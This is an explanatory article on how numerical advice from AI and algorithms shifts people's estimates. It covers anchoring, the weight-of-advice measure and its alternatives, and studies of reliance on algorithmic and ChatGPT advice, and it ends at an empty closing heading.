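# How numerical advice from AI pulls human estimates

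## What happens when an AI gives advice as a number?

AI systems often give advice as a number, such as a price, a probability, a grade or a sales forecast. Since about the 1970s, psychologists have studied how irrelevant numbers distort estimates, and since the 1990s they have also studied how people use numerical advice from one another. Researchers now use the methods of both fields to study advice from algorithms and language models.

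Zestimates are a familiar example. They are selling prices that a machine-learning model predicts for houses, published by Zillow, an American property website. Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues mention them in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) as an everyday counterpart to their own experiments, in which people priced New York apartments with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, along with the model's predicted price. They could then name any price they liked.

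Suppose a buyer views a flat and values it at $600,000, and an AI then values it at $750,000. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) lists the options for someone in this position: ignore the other opinion, adopt it completely, or adjust their own opinion some way towards it.

If the advice is a label, meaning a category such as "good value" or "overpriced", a person can't move partway toward it. Suppose a flat's asking price is $640,000. If the buyer thinks it is overpriced and the AI returns "good value", the buyer can only keep their own view or adopt the AI's answer. A buyer who keeps their view may feel a little less sure of it, but makes the same decision they would have made without the AI.

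A buyer may find an AI's $750,000 valuation of a flat absurd and still raise their own estimate from $600,000 to $645,000, thinking the valuation must be partly right. If the flat is really worth $610,000, the buyer's estimate was $10,000 too low and is now $35,000 too high. The higher estimate makes the asking price look fair, so the buyer will overpay.

Common definitions of overreliance on AI fit this case badly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually define it as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or as delegating to a system when one shouldn't. Taken literally, the first part of that definition doesn't cover the buyer, who never adopted $750,000. It works much better for models that predict a discrete category, which, according to the paper, were typical in the studies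 of AI-assisted decisions that multiplied around 2020.

### Anchors and advice

A number can influence people's estimates even when they have no reason to believe it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% for groups that got a 10 and 45% for groups that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

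Psychologists call this anchoring, the drift of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even when that number carries no information. A person's own first guess can also act as an anchor. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, while another group had the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few terms and then not adjusted upwards enough. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that participants in one of their pricing experiments also anchored on their own earlier estimates, which were on the screen as they gave their final ones.

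Doctors also anchor on numbers. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, sent Iowa family physicians the case of a woman with a possible pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal and is notoriously hard to diagnose. The questionnaire asked some of them whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1%, and asked others the same question with 90%. The physicians then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% in the first group and 53% in the second.

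The physicians also had to say what they would do next, and the two groups' treatment plans did not differ, even though their estimates were thirty points apart. One possible reason is that Brewer and colleagues sorted the plans into only three levels (wait, test, or treat and hospitalize). Well over half of the physicians chose testing, which is reasonable at both 23% and 53%. The researchers consider other explanations and do not settle on one. Whatever the reason, an effect on estimates does not necessarily carry over to decisions.

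An AI's number can carry information about the quantity being estimated, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune. The wheel has no connection with the United Nations, so any movement towards its number is error. But a valuation model draws on floor areas and past sales, and a buyer who ignores its estimate loses useful information. In Yaniv's first study, students who saw one other student's guess at the date of a historical event cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Movement towards advice is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. Some of it may be anchoring, but that part is hard to separate from sensible use of the information.

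Researchers do not always separate the effect of an arbitrary anchor from the effect of advice. Brewer and colleagues never told the physicians that 1% and 90% were arbitrary, so a physician could have taken "more or less than 90%?" as a hint. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses the term "anchoring effect" for experts' movement towards an AI's percentage estimates, although those estimates were real advice about the case in hand.

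### The judge-advisor system

To measure how far advice moved someone, an experimenter has to know what that person thought beforehand. In the judge-advisor system, which psychologists credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), a person in the role of judge makes an initial estimate, receives another estimate as advice, and then gives a final estimate. Most research on advice taking uses this method, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In studies of AI assistance, the AI is the advisor.

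Yaniv's first study is a typical example. Thirty students answered fifteen questions about the dates of events in the last 300 years. They learned only afterwards that they would see the same questions again, each with their own earlier answer and an advisor's answer, which the computer drew at random from fifty answers given by earlier participants. On one sample screen, the question is when the Suez Canal first opened, the initial estimate is 1905, and advisor K's estimate is 1830. The students got no feedback during the study, but they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

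The standard measure of the result is the weight of advice, or WOA:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice (WOA) measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (the person weighed 164). A participant who first guessed 150 pounds and changed the guess to 155 after seeing the advice would have moved 5 of the 13 pounds toward it, for a WOA of 5/13, or 0.38. Staying at 150 would score 0, and moving to 163 would score 1. The measure has problems, including that it is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, but it remains in use. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies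 the same fraction to forecasts that people revise after an AI's recommendation.

Rearranging the formula makes the buyer's trouble easier to see. The final estimate is a weighted average of the other two:

final estimate = (1 − WOA) × initial estimate + WOA × advice

Subtract the true value from both sides, and the same holds for the errors, provided that one counts overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative:

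final error = (1 − WOA) × initial error + WOA × error of the advice

The buyer moved $45,000 of the $150,000 between their own estimate and the AI's, a WOA of 0.3. The buyer's initial error was −$10,000 and the AI's was +$140,000, so the buyer's final error was 0.7 × (−$10,000) + 0.3 × $140,000, or $35,000. A buyer who started with exactly the right price and moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's estimate would have ended up $42,000 too high, which is 30% of the AI's error.

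Moving partway towards a wrong number can also improve the judge's estimate when the judge and advisor err in opposite directions, because their errors partly cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the judge's 1905 was 36 years too late and the advisor's 1830 was 39 years too early. A judge who moved a little under halfway (a WOA of 0.48) would reach the right year, even though the advice was slightly worse than the judge's own guess. When both err in the same direction, the judge gains only if the advice is closer to the truth.

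### Counting switches

When an AI's advice is a label instead of a number, researchers can't measure how far a person's estimate moves toward it, so they count how often people change their answers. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had people read about a speed date and predict whether one of the pair would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their own.

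Yin and colleagues computed two figures from this. The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which the person's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the same share, calculated only for tasks on which the person initially disagreed with the model.

The switch fraction and the agreement fraction can differ widely. Someone who does twenty tasks, disagrees with the model on five and switches to its answer on two of those has a switch fraction of 0.4 and an agreement fraction of 0.85, but 15 of the 17 agreements were already there before the person saw the model's answer. Yin and colleagues' experiment shows some sign that such agreements dilute the measured effect of the model. They told different groups that the model had different levels of accuracy. Before participants had any feedback on its actual performance, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the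 variation in switch fractions and under 4% of the variation in agreement fractions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) likewise treats switching as the stricter measure of trust.

WOA is the closest equivalent to a switch fraction for numbers. A simpler measure is how close the final estimate is to the AI's number, which Goldstein and colleagues used at first. But closeness, like agreement, doesn't show that the advice had an effect, because the person may have been close already. In their third experiment, they also collected initial estimates so they could calculate WOA. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that WOA is the only one of the usual measures of reliance on AI that can be applied to numerical estimates.

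A single answer is harder to classify when the advice is a number than when it is a choice between options. With a choice, the person either switches or doesn't, and if the question has a correct answer, each outcome is easy to classify. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for instance, counts it as overtrust when a participant gives up a correct choice for the AI's wrong one, and as undertrust when a participant keeps a wrong choice although the AI is right. A judge who goes from 150 to 155 pounds on advice of 163 fits neither description, having trusted the advice somewhat when trusting it more would have given a better estimate.

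Logg and colleagues believe that choosing between one's own judgment and an algorithm's is also somewhat different psychologically from revising an estimate, because people can endorse an advisor and then fail to act on the advice. Weight of advice (WOA) measures the change in the estimate itself.

### Distance and discounting

Advice distance is the gap between the advice and the judge's initial estimate. In an example of Yaniv's, a judge who believes two places are 10 miles apart hears 15 miles from one advisor and 80 from another. The advice distances are 5 and 70 miles, and the larger one may lead the judge to think that someone is badly mistaken.

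Egocentric discounting means giving one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. The students in Yaniv's first study were, if anything, slightly less accurate than their advisors, with an average error of about 56 years against 50, so roughly equal weighting would have made sense. But their average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.27, where 0.5 means equal weighting, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. People in the wheel-of-fortune study made the opposite mistake and moved their estimates a long way towards an uninformative number.

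## How is the pull of a number measured?

An average weight of advice (WOA), such as the 0.27 for Yaniv's students, summarizes a separate fraction for each answer. Some of those fractions can't be calculated or are absurdly large, and very different sets of answers can have the same average. Researchers can use other measures, and the choice can change what a study appears to find.

### Where the weight of advice breaks down

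When the advice equals the initial estimate, the WOA formula divides by zero. Someone who guesses that the person in Logg and colleagues' photograph weighs 163 pounds, and is then advised "163 pounds", has no WOA, whatever their final answer. Researchers have to leave such answers out, although hearing one's own number from someone else can have an effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports six experiments in which judges gained more confidence the closer the advice was to their own estimate, even when they didn't change the estimate. WOA measures only changes in the estimate, so a judge who hears a slightly different number and becomes much surer of their original one scores 0.

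When the advice is close but not equal to the judge's first estimate, WOA can be calculated but means little. A judge who goes from 162 to 165 pounds on advice of 163 has a WOA of 3, and one who goes from 162 to 160 has a WOA of −2. A judge who makes the same three-pound change from 120 to 123 on the same advice has a WOA of only 0.07. A single extreme value can greatly change an average. If nine people have a WOA of 0.3 and a tenth has 3, the mean is 0.57.

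A common remedy is clipping, or replacing every value below 0 with 0 and every value above 1 with 1. But clipping can make advice appear to have an effect when it had none. Suppose ten people ignore the advice but don't remember their first answers exactly, so that five give second answers 5 pounds nearer to the advice and five give second answers 5 pounds further away. If the advice was 10 pounds from their first answers, their WOAs are 0.5 and −0.5, and the average is correctly 0. Clipping turns each −0.5 into 0, which raises the average to 0.25. *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that clipping may also pull the mean towards the middle of the range and mask how strongly people anchored.

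A WOA above 1 can be sensible. Suppose someone starts from even odds, looks at a case and becomes 60% sure of one answer. An AI that has looked at separate evidence is 70% sure of the same answer. The combined evidence justifies about 78% confidence, because odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 multiply to 3.5 to 1. Moving from 60% to 78% on advice of 70% gives a WOA of 1.8. Clipping that to 1 would make it look as if the person had simply adopted the AI's figure. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) clipped only values above 5 or below −5, to allow for people who end up more confident than the advice.

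### Comparing groups

Anchoring researchers usually don't collect an initial estimate from each participant. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked a calibration group to estimate uncertain quantities without an anchor. For each quantity, they used the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates as the low and high anchors. Other participants then said whether the true value was higher or lower than one of the anchors, and gave their own estimate. The experiment included 15 quantities and 156 Berkeley students, 53 of them in the calibration group, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs it to test AI agents that simulate participants.

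The measure that comes from this work is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the two groups gave the same median estimate, and an index of 1 means their medians were as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the index for people is usually around 0.4 to 0.6. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, medians of 25% and 45% after anchors of 10 and 65 give an index of 20/55, or 0.36. The index for the Iowa physicians, calculated from average estimates instead of medians, is 30/89, or 0.34.

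Participants are randomly assigned to an anchor, so the two groups should know about equally much, and a gap between their estimates that is too large for chance must come from the anchors. The experimenter also sets the distance between the anchors, which is the index's denominator, so it is never close to zero. However, the index applies only to groups and does not show the effect of each anchor separately. Suppose that the calibration group's median is 50 and the anchors are 20 and 80. If the two anchored groups have medians of 35 and 65, the index is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the medians are 50 and 80, although the low anchor then had no effect and the high anchor moved the median all the way to 80. Only a comparison with the calibration group can distinguish these cases.

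The index also doesn't show whether people moved towards the number because they trusted it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though its subjects are language models. The models were given the same high and low numbers under two descriptions, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable source, and an index was calculated for each. The difference between the two indices is the part of the pull that depends on the source. If people had an index of 0.2 for random numbers and 0.5 for the same numbers from a trusted source, 0.3 of the pull would depend on the source, and 0.2 would occur even when they had no reason to trust the number. This version of the index uses logarithms, so an estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.5 counts the same as one that is too low by that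 factor.

Reviews of anchoring often measure the pull in standard deviations instead. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 1,280 comparisons between people given high anchors and people given low ones, and finds that their estimates differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. This gap is large relative to the ordinary differences between people's answers, but it doesn't measure what share of the distance to the anchor people moved.

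The usual anchoring experiments are bad at measuring how easily a particular person is anchored. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Zugspitze, a German mountain, after showing them a high or a low anchor. The anchors clearly worked on 14 of the 17 usable questions. The researchers then calculated four susceptibility scores for each person and checked whether people strongly anchored on one question were also strongly anchored on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the best of the four scores reached 0.15, and the other three were no better than zero. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found much the same in 41 studies with 9,825 participants, where the average correlation between a person's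 scores on different questions was about 0.13.

WOA does better here because people are fairly consistent in how far they move towards advice. But Röseler and colleagues deny that this consistency shows a susceptibility to anchoring, because someone who ignores the advice may be strongly anchored on their own first guess.

### Regression weights

Instead of calculating a fraction for each answer, researchers can fit one equation to all the answers together:

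final estimate = constant + b₁ × initial estimate + b₂ × advice

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the weights that best predict the final estimates. Calculating them doesn't require dividing by the advice distance, so an answer for which the advice was one pound away has little effect on the balance between the two weights, though it might have badly distorted an average WOA. The weights also don't have to add up to 1.

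In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) argue for this approach over ratios, which they think restrict research to one kind of experiment. Their version also estimates how the weight of advice varies between people and between questions. Rebholz (2023) applied it to people who received three pieces of advice at once, and to people whose WOA can't be calculated because they revised someone else's estimate without having made their own.

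Regression weights are hard to estimate when the initial estimates and the advice are closely related, as they may be when the judge and the advisor have the same information. In the extreme case, an AI's number is always exactly 10 above the judge's initial estimate, and the judge's final estimate is always 4 above the initial one. The judge may be giving the advice a weight of 0.4, or may habitually add 4 when revising, and more data of this kind can't show which. In real data the relation is looser, so the weights can be estimated, but imprecisely.

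### The normalised ratio

*Stuck on Suggestions* uses regression alongside a ratio that it takes from Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*:

normalised ratio = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts and not its direction. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody has to clip it, and it is undefined only when all three numbers are the same. For a judge who ends up somewhere between the initial estimate and the advice, it equals WOA. Outside that range the two come apart:

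| Initial estimate | Advice | Final estimate | WOA | Clipped WOA | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 160 | 155 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 160 | 170 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 160 | 140 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 150 | 155 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |

The judge who went from 150 to 140 moved away from the advice, but has the same normalised ratio as someone who moved a third of the way towards it. The further a judge moves away from the advice, or past it, the closer the ratio comes to 0.5. When the advice matches the initial estimate, any change gives a ratio of exactly 0.5.

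Ordinary inconsistency can therefore look like moderate reliance on the advice. In the pathology experiment, the ratio averaged 0.51, and a regression gave weights of 0.55 to the experts' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes this agreement as support for the ratio. But the experts made their two estimates of each image two weeks apart, so some answers would probably have changed without any AI, and the ratio counts every change as a response to the AI. The regression weight is better evidence than the ratio.

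### Why averages mislead

A mean WOA of 0.4 arises if everyone moves 40% of the way to the advice, but also if 40% of people adopt the advice outright and 60% ignore it. Suppose everyone's initial estimate is exactly right and the advice is 50 units too high. If everyone moves 40% of the way, they all end up 20 units too high. If 40% adopt the advice, those people are 50 units too high and the rest are still right. The average error is 20 units either way, and a regression would give the advice a weight of about 0.4 in both cases.

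Which group is worse off depends on how large an error must be to do harm. If errors below 25 units are harmless, nobody is harmed in the group where everyone moved 40%, but two in five people in the other group are harmed. If even a 10-unit error does harm, everyone in the first group is harmed, but most people in the second are not. A committee that used its members' median estimate would be 20 units off in the first group and exactly right in the second.

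An average can also misrepresent what people believe about an advisor. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses the formula w/(1 − w) to convert a mean WOA, w, into how precise people think an AI is compared with their own prior forecast. A mean of 0.4 gives 0.67, which would mean that people think the AI is about two-thirds as precise as they are. That describes the group in which everyone moves 40%, but it describes no one in the group where 60% treat the AI's estimate as worthless and 40% treat their own as worthless.

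People who either adopt or ignore advice also lose the chance for their own errors and the adviser's to cancel out. In the Suez Canal example, only a judge who compromises can get close to the right year.

### Decline, adopt or compromise

Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that values of weight of advice (WOA) typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Some people choose either their own estimate (0) or the advice (1), and others average the two.

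In a paper that first appeared in 2021, Vodrahalli and colleagues measured the pull of AI advice more simply, by separating whether people move at all (activation) from how far they move (integration). Crowdworkers judged questions such as which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic, and marked on a slider how sure they were. They then saw advice and could move the slider. Some were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people, but both groups saw the same advice, based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants.

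Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a person as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length, the width of its knob. For paintings, the activation rate was 52.3% with advice labelled as AI and 46.0% with advice labelled as human. For sarcasm, it was 34.0% with the AI label and 39.8% with the human label. These differences matched participants' beliefs that an AI would be better than the average person at dating paintings and worse at spotting sarcasm. Among activated people, the researchers found no significant difference between the two labels in how far they moved the slider. An average WOA would have combined whether people moved with how far they moved. The split is still coarse, because it groups people who adopted the advice with people who compromised. It also counts anyone who was already more than 96.5% sure as unmoved when the advice agreed with them, because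 less than 3.5% of the slider was left.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, keep all three responses apart. In the first stage of their model, a judge declines the advice (WOA = 0), adopts it (WOA = 1) or decides to compromise. The probabilities are:

P(decline) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(adopt) = exp(b) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(compromise) = 1 − P(decline) − P(adopt)

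Here a and b are weighted sums of whatever might affect the choice, such as the advice distance or the advisor's competence. When both are 0, each response has a probability of one third. A larger a makes declining more likely, and a larger b makes adopting more likely. The second stage applies only to judges who compromise. Their WOA follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and the same factors can shift its mean, μ, and its spread. The name for this kind of model is "dual hurdle", and it implies that:

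mean WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

If 30% of judges keep their own estimate, 10% adopt the advice and 60% compromise by moving halfway toward it on average, the mean weight on the advice is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.4 again. The judges who compromise weight their own estimate and the advice equally on average, even though judges overall seem to favor their own estimates.

Himmelstein and Budescu suspected that some of the egocentric discounting in earlier studies came from judges who declined the advice. Their reanalysis of data from *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* supports this only in part. Advice close to a judge's initial estimate got little weight because judges often declined it. But the general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from judges who compromised and still stayed closer to their own estimates than to the advice.

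The choice of measure also matters for Logg and colleagues' finding that people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. Rebholz used regression weights and found this preference in laypeople but not in experts. Himmelstein and Budescu used the dual-hurdle model and found that both groups were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm. The preference was not explained by how compromisers averaged. Both results can be right if, for example, the algorithm also led more experts to decline its advice, because the average weight would then show no difference even though the experts were responding to the source.

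The model does not allow WOA values below 0 or above 1, so researchers must drop them or clip them to 0 or 1. With clipping, a judge who moved slightly away from the advice counts as having declined it, and one who overshot counts as having adopted it. A judge may also decline advice without rejecting it, because the advice was close to their own estimate and confirmed it. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as low in effort and the second as high in effort, but researchers fit the model to estimates, which do not measure effort.

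The largest application of the model so far is *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026. It covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was relatively rare, so a group in which 40% adopt the advice and nobody compromises would be unusual. But the mix varied widely between studies and participants, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. The public abstract doesn't give percentages for the three responses.

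## How far do people move towards an AI's number?

Most of what psychologists know about the weight of advice (WOA) comes from studies of human advisors, which give a baseline for AI. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports the meta-analysis's overall average as 0.39. At that weight, a buyer who values a flat at $600,000 and hears $750,000 would move 39% of the way, to $658,500. Bailey and colleagues ran their main literature search in February 2020, so the baseline predates ChatGPT.

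### What people believe about the advisor

Of the features Bailey and colleagues examined, only cues about the quality of the advice had an independent effect on how far people moved on average. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it was poor, for example by calling the advisor a novice. They moved 37% when the description was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48% when it suggested good advice. Compared with neutral descriptions, favourable ones therefore had about twice as large an effect as unfavourable ones. People's age, gender and culture (how individualist their country was) made no detectable difference.

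Some of these descriptions are informative. Researchers sometimes present advice as the average of several people's estimates, which Bailey and colleagues count as a sign of high quality. Such averages tend to be more accurate than one person's guess, so it is sensible to give them extra weight. The word "algorithm" is vaguer, since it could refer to a weather model or a few lines of arithmetic.

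In the best-known test of the word "algorithm", Logg and colleagues asked people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds. People who read that an algorithm had computed it had an average WOA of 0.45, which was half again as high as the 0.30 for people who read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The algorithm simply averaged 415 people's guesses, so both descriptions were true and only the label differed.

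Logg and colleagues found the same preference when 215 people forecast the positions of songs on the Billboard chart, and when 286 people predicted how someone would rate a potential date. Researchers in the field, whom they asked to predict the result of the dating experiment, expected people to favour human advice. The preference weakened when people had to choose whether an algorithm's estimate or their own would determine their bonus, perhaps because people think highly of their own judgment, whatever they think of algorithms. These experiments all date from 2019 or earlier, when few participants could have had a chatbot in mind.

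Fu and Hanaki (2024) tested advice from a language model in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. In their experiment at Osaka University, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each one a human had written. Ten articles were entirely human-written, ten were entirely written by GPT-2 (an early language model), and ten began with human text and continued with text from GPT-2. After making an initial estimate, 45 of the students saw an estimate from ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and 42 saw another student's initial estimate. The software picked each ChatGPT estimate at random from 24 answers per article that the researchers had collected from GPT-4 in advance.

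The average WOA was 0.59 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.33 for other students' advice. But ChatGPT's estimates were hardly more accurate, with an average error of 27.9 percentage points compared with 28.1 for the students' estimates. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 39.7 points. One reason for ChatGPT's mediocre performance may be that it was asked how "real" each article was, with no mention of the share of human-written text.

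Fu and Hanaki showed the two groups different numbers, whereas Logg and colleagues showed both groups the same ones. The advice from GPT-4 and the advice from students could have differed in how far it typically lay from a person's first estimate, or in how plausible it looked. The gap between 0.59 and 0.33 may therefore reflect the numbers as well as their stated source.

Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions in 2025 with 133 other students:

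| Source of advice | Year | Average WOA | Average error of the advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 27.9 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 28.1 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 27.8 |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 28.4 |
| Academic linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 30.8 |

In 2025 participants gave the most weight to the linguists' advice, although the linguists' estimates were the least accurate. Fu and Hanaki give the linguists' accuracy only for reference, because the eleven linguists, unlike the students, had no financial reason to try hard. Participants knew only that the advice came from university linguists, and they evidently took this as a sign of quality.

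The weight on ChatGPT's advice fell from 0.59 to 0.51 between the two waves, even though the later students used ChatGPT more often in daily life. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed, but their survey gives little support for this. They asked the students whether AI or humans would do better at the task. Among those advised by ChatGPT, the proportion who favoured AI did not differ detectably between the waves. Students gave more weight to advice from the kind of source they had said would do better, but those who used ChatGPT often did not give its advice more weight.

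People will also pay for advice from an algorithm that seems competent. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants saw twelve months of prices for each of ten stocks and forecast, on their own, each stock's price 30 days later. They then stated the most they would pay for advice on each forecast, from 0 to 10 points. The computer drew a random price for the advice on each stock, and participants whose limit was at least that high bought the advice at that price. The others got no advice. The limit decided whether participants bought the advice but not what they paid, so they had no reason to misstate it.

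Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or students. Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithm's forecasts. They relied on them as heavily as on the analysts' and relied least on the students'. In the first experiment, the algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three. Participants earned 20 points for a perfect forecast and lost one point for each percentage point of error, so advice bought for 5 points had to reduce the error by 5 percentage points to break even. The advice generally didn't reduce the error that much, so participants lost money on it.

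Hanaki and colleagues wondered whether their detailed description of the algorithm had made it sound too sophisticated, so they varied the description in a second experiment. They also gave more frequent feedback, including on what participants had gained or lost from buying advice. The detailed description did not significantly raise what participants would pay, and participants kept overpaying despite the feedback. They responded mainly to whether their forecasts had improved and gave too little weight to whether the improvement was worth the price.

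### Expertise and difficulty

Logg and colleagues compared 301 laypeople with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, and this reduced their accuracy.

In one study, doctors gave an algorithm's estimates more weight than laypeople did in the photograph experiment. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe this 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues, in which general practitioners read realistic cases of patients whose symptoms might indicate cancer. The doctors estimated the probability of cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate and revised their own. Their average WOA was 0.54.

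The two groups of professionals had different reasons to trust their advisor. The doctors in Pálfi and colleagues' study received advice from a validated cancer-risk algorithm, built for the judgment they were making. The security professionals read only that an estimate came from "an algorithm", and at least one of their tasks, guessing a person's weight, had nothing to do with their profession. Experts may give less weight than other people to a number from an anonymous source, but about as much weight to advice from a recognised tool. These two studies can't settle this because they differ in many other ways, and the doctors' patients were hypothetical.

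People should be more willing to take advice on difficult questions, because they are less confident in their own answers. Bailey and colleagues found some support for this. People moved further towards the advice on subjective or uncertain estimates, such as sales forecasts, than on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, but only when the description of the advisor was neutral. When people know nothing about the advisor, they may decide how far to move based on how sure they are of their own answer.

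### Stakes and pay

In most advice experiments, students answer trivia questions for small sums, and people may behave differently when a month's salary is at stake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied this using five seasons of a Norwegian game show, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Contestants estimate quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and win a round if they come closer to the truth than the average answer of viewers playing along in an app. A contestant can get advice three times during the game, once from friends or family, once from celebrities, and once in the form of the average answer from app players in their home town.

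The data cover 49 contestants and 144 pieces of advice for which WOA could be calculated. The average WOA was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.64, so contestants gave advice slightly more weight than their own estimates. They adopted it outright 22% of the time and rejected it outright 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people adopted advice 2% to 13% of the time and rejected it 25% to 60% of the time.

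The evidence for high stakes as an explanation is mixed. Contestants saved their advice for the later, more valuable rounds, even though the questions were no harder. But in the final round, the correlation between the sum at stake and how far they moved was only 0.001, though with just 39 observations. Having asked for the advice did not seem to matter either. Most contestants who reached the last rounds with advice left had to use it then or lose it, and they gave it about as much weight as those who had chosen to use it earlier. Politeness is another possible explanation, because contestants who ignored their friends or a celebrity did so to their faces on national television. But they gave similar weight to the home-town average, which nobody in the studio had to defend.

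The contestants were open to advice, but it hardly helped them. Their average error was 22% of the answer scale, the same as if they had ignored it entirely. In 117 of 147 cases, the contestant and the advisor were both too high or both too low, so their errors had few chances to cancel out.

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) varied how they paid almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Participants received a fixed payment, a payment that depended on their accuracy, or a prize if they did better than others. About a third had no advice. The others saw the estimate of a machine-learning model trained on some 12,000 listings, and the researchers told half of them that the advice also drew on five people who knew the local market.

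Greiner and colleagues found that both forms of incentive pay made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. When the advice came from the model alone, paying for accuracy raised the average WOA by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on later ones. Mentioning the human experts also raised WOA, mainly among people on fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues note that incentives had the opposite effect in experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), where they led people to work harder on their own answers when they should have relied on the algorithm.

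Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune's number on estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but here it increased reliance on advice. This suggests that people move towards an algorithm's number partly by choice, and more readily when they are paid for accuracy. Their final estimates weren't reliably more accurate, though, because initial estimates and use of the advice varied so much that a rise of 0.09 in weight of advice (WOA) had little visible effect on the errors.

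### Why the averages should not be ranked

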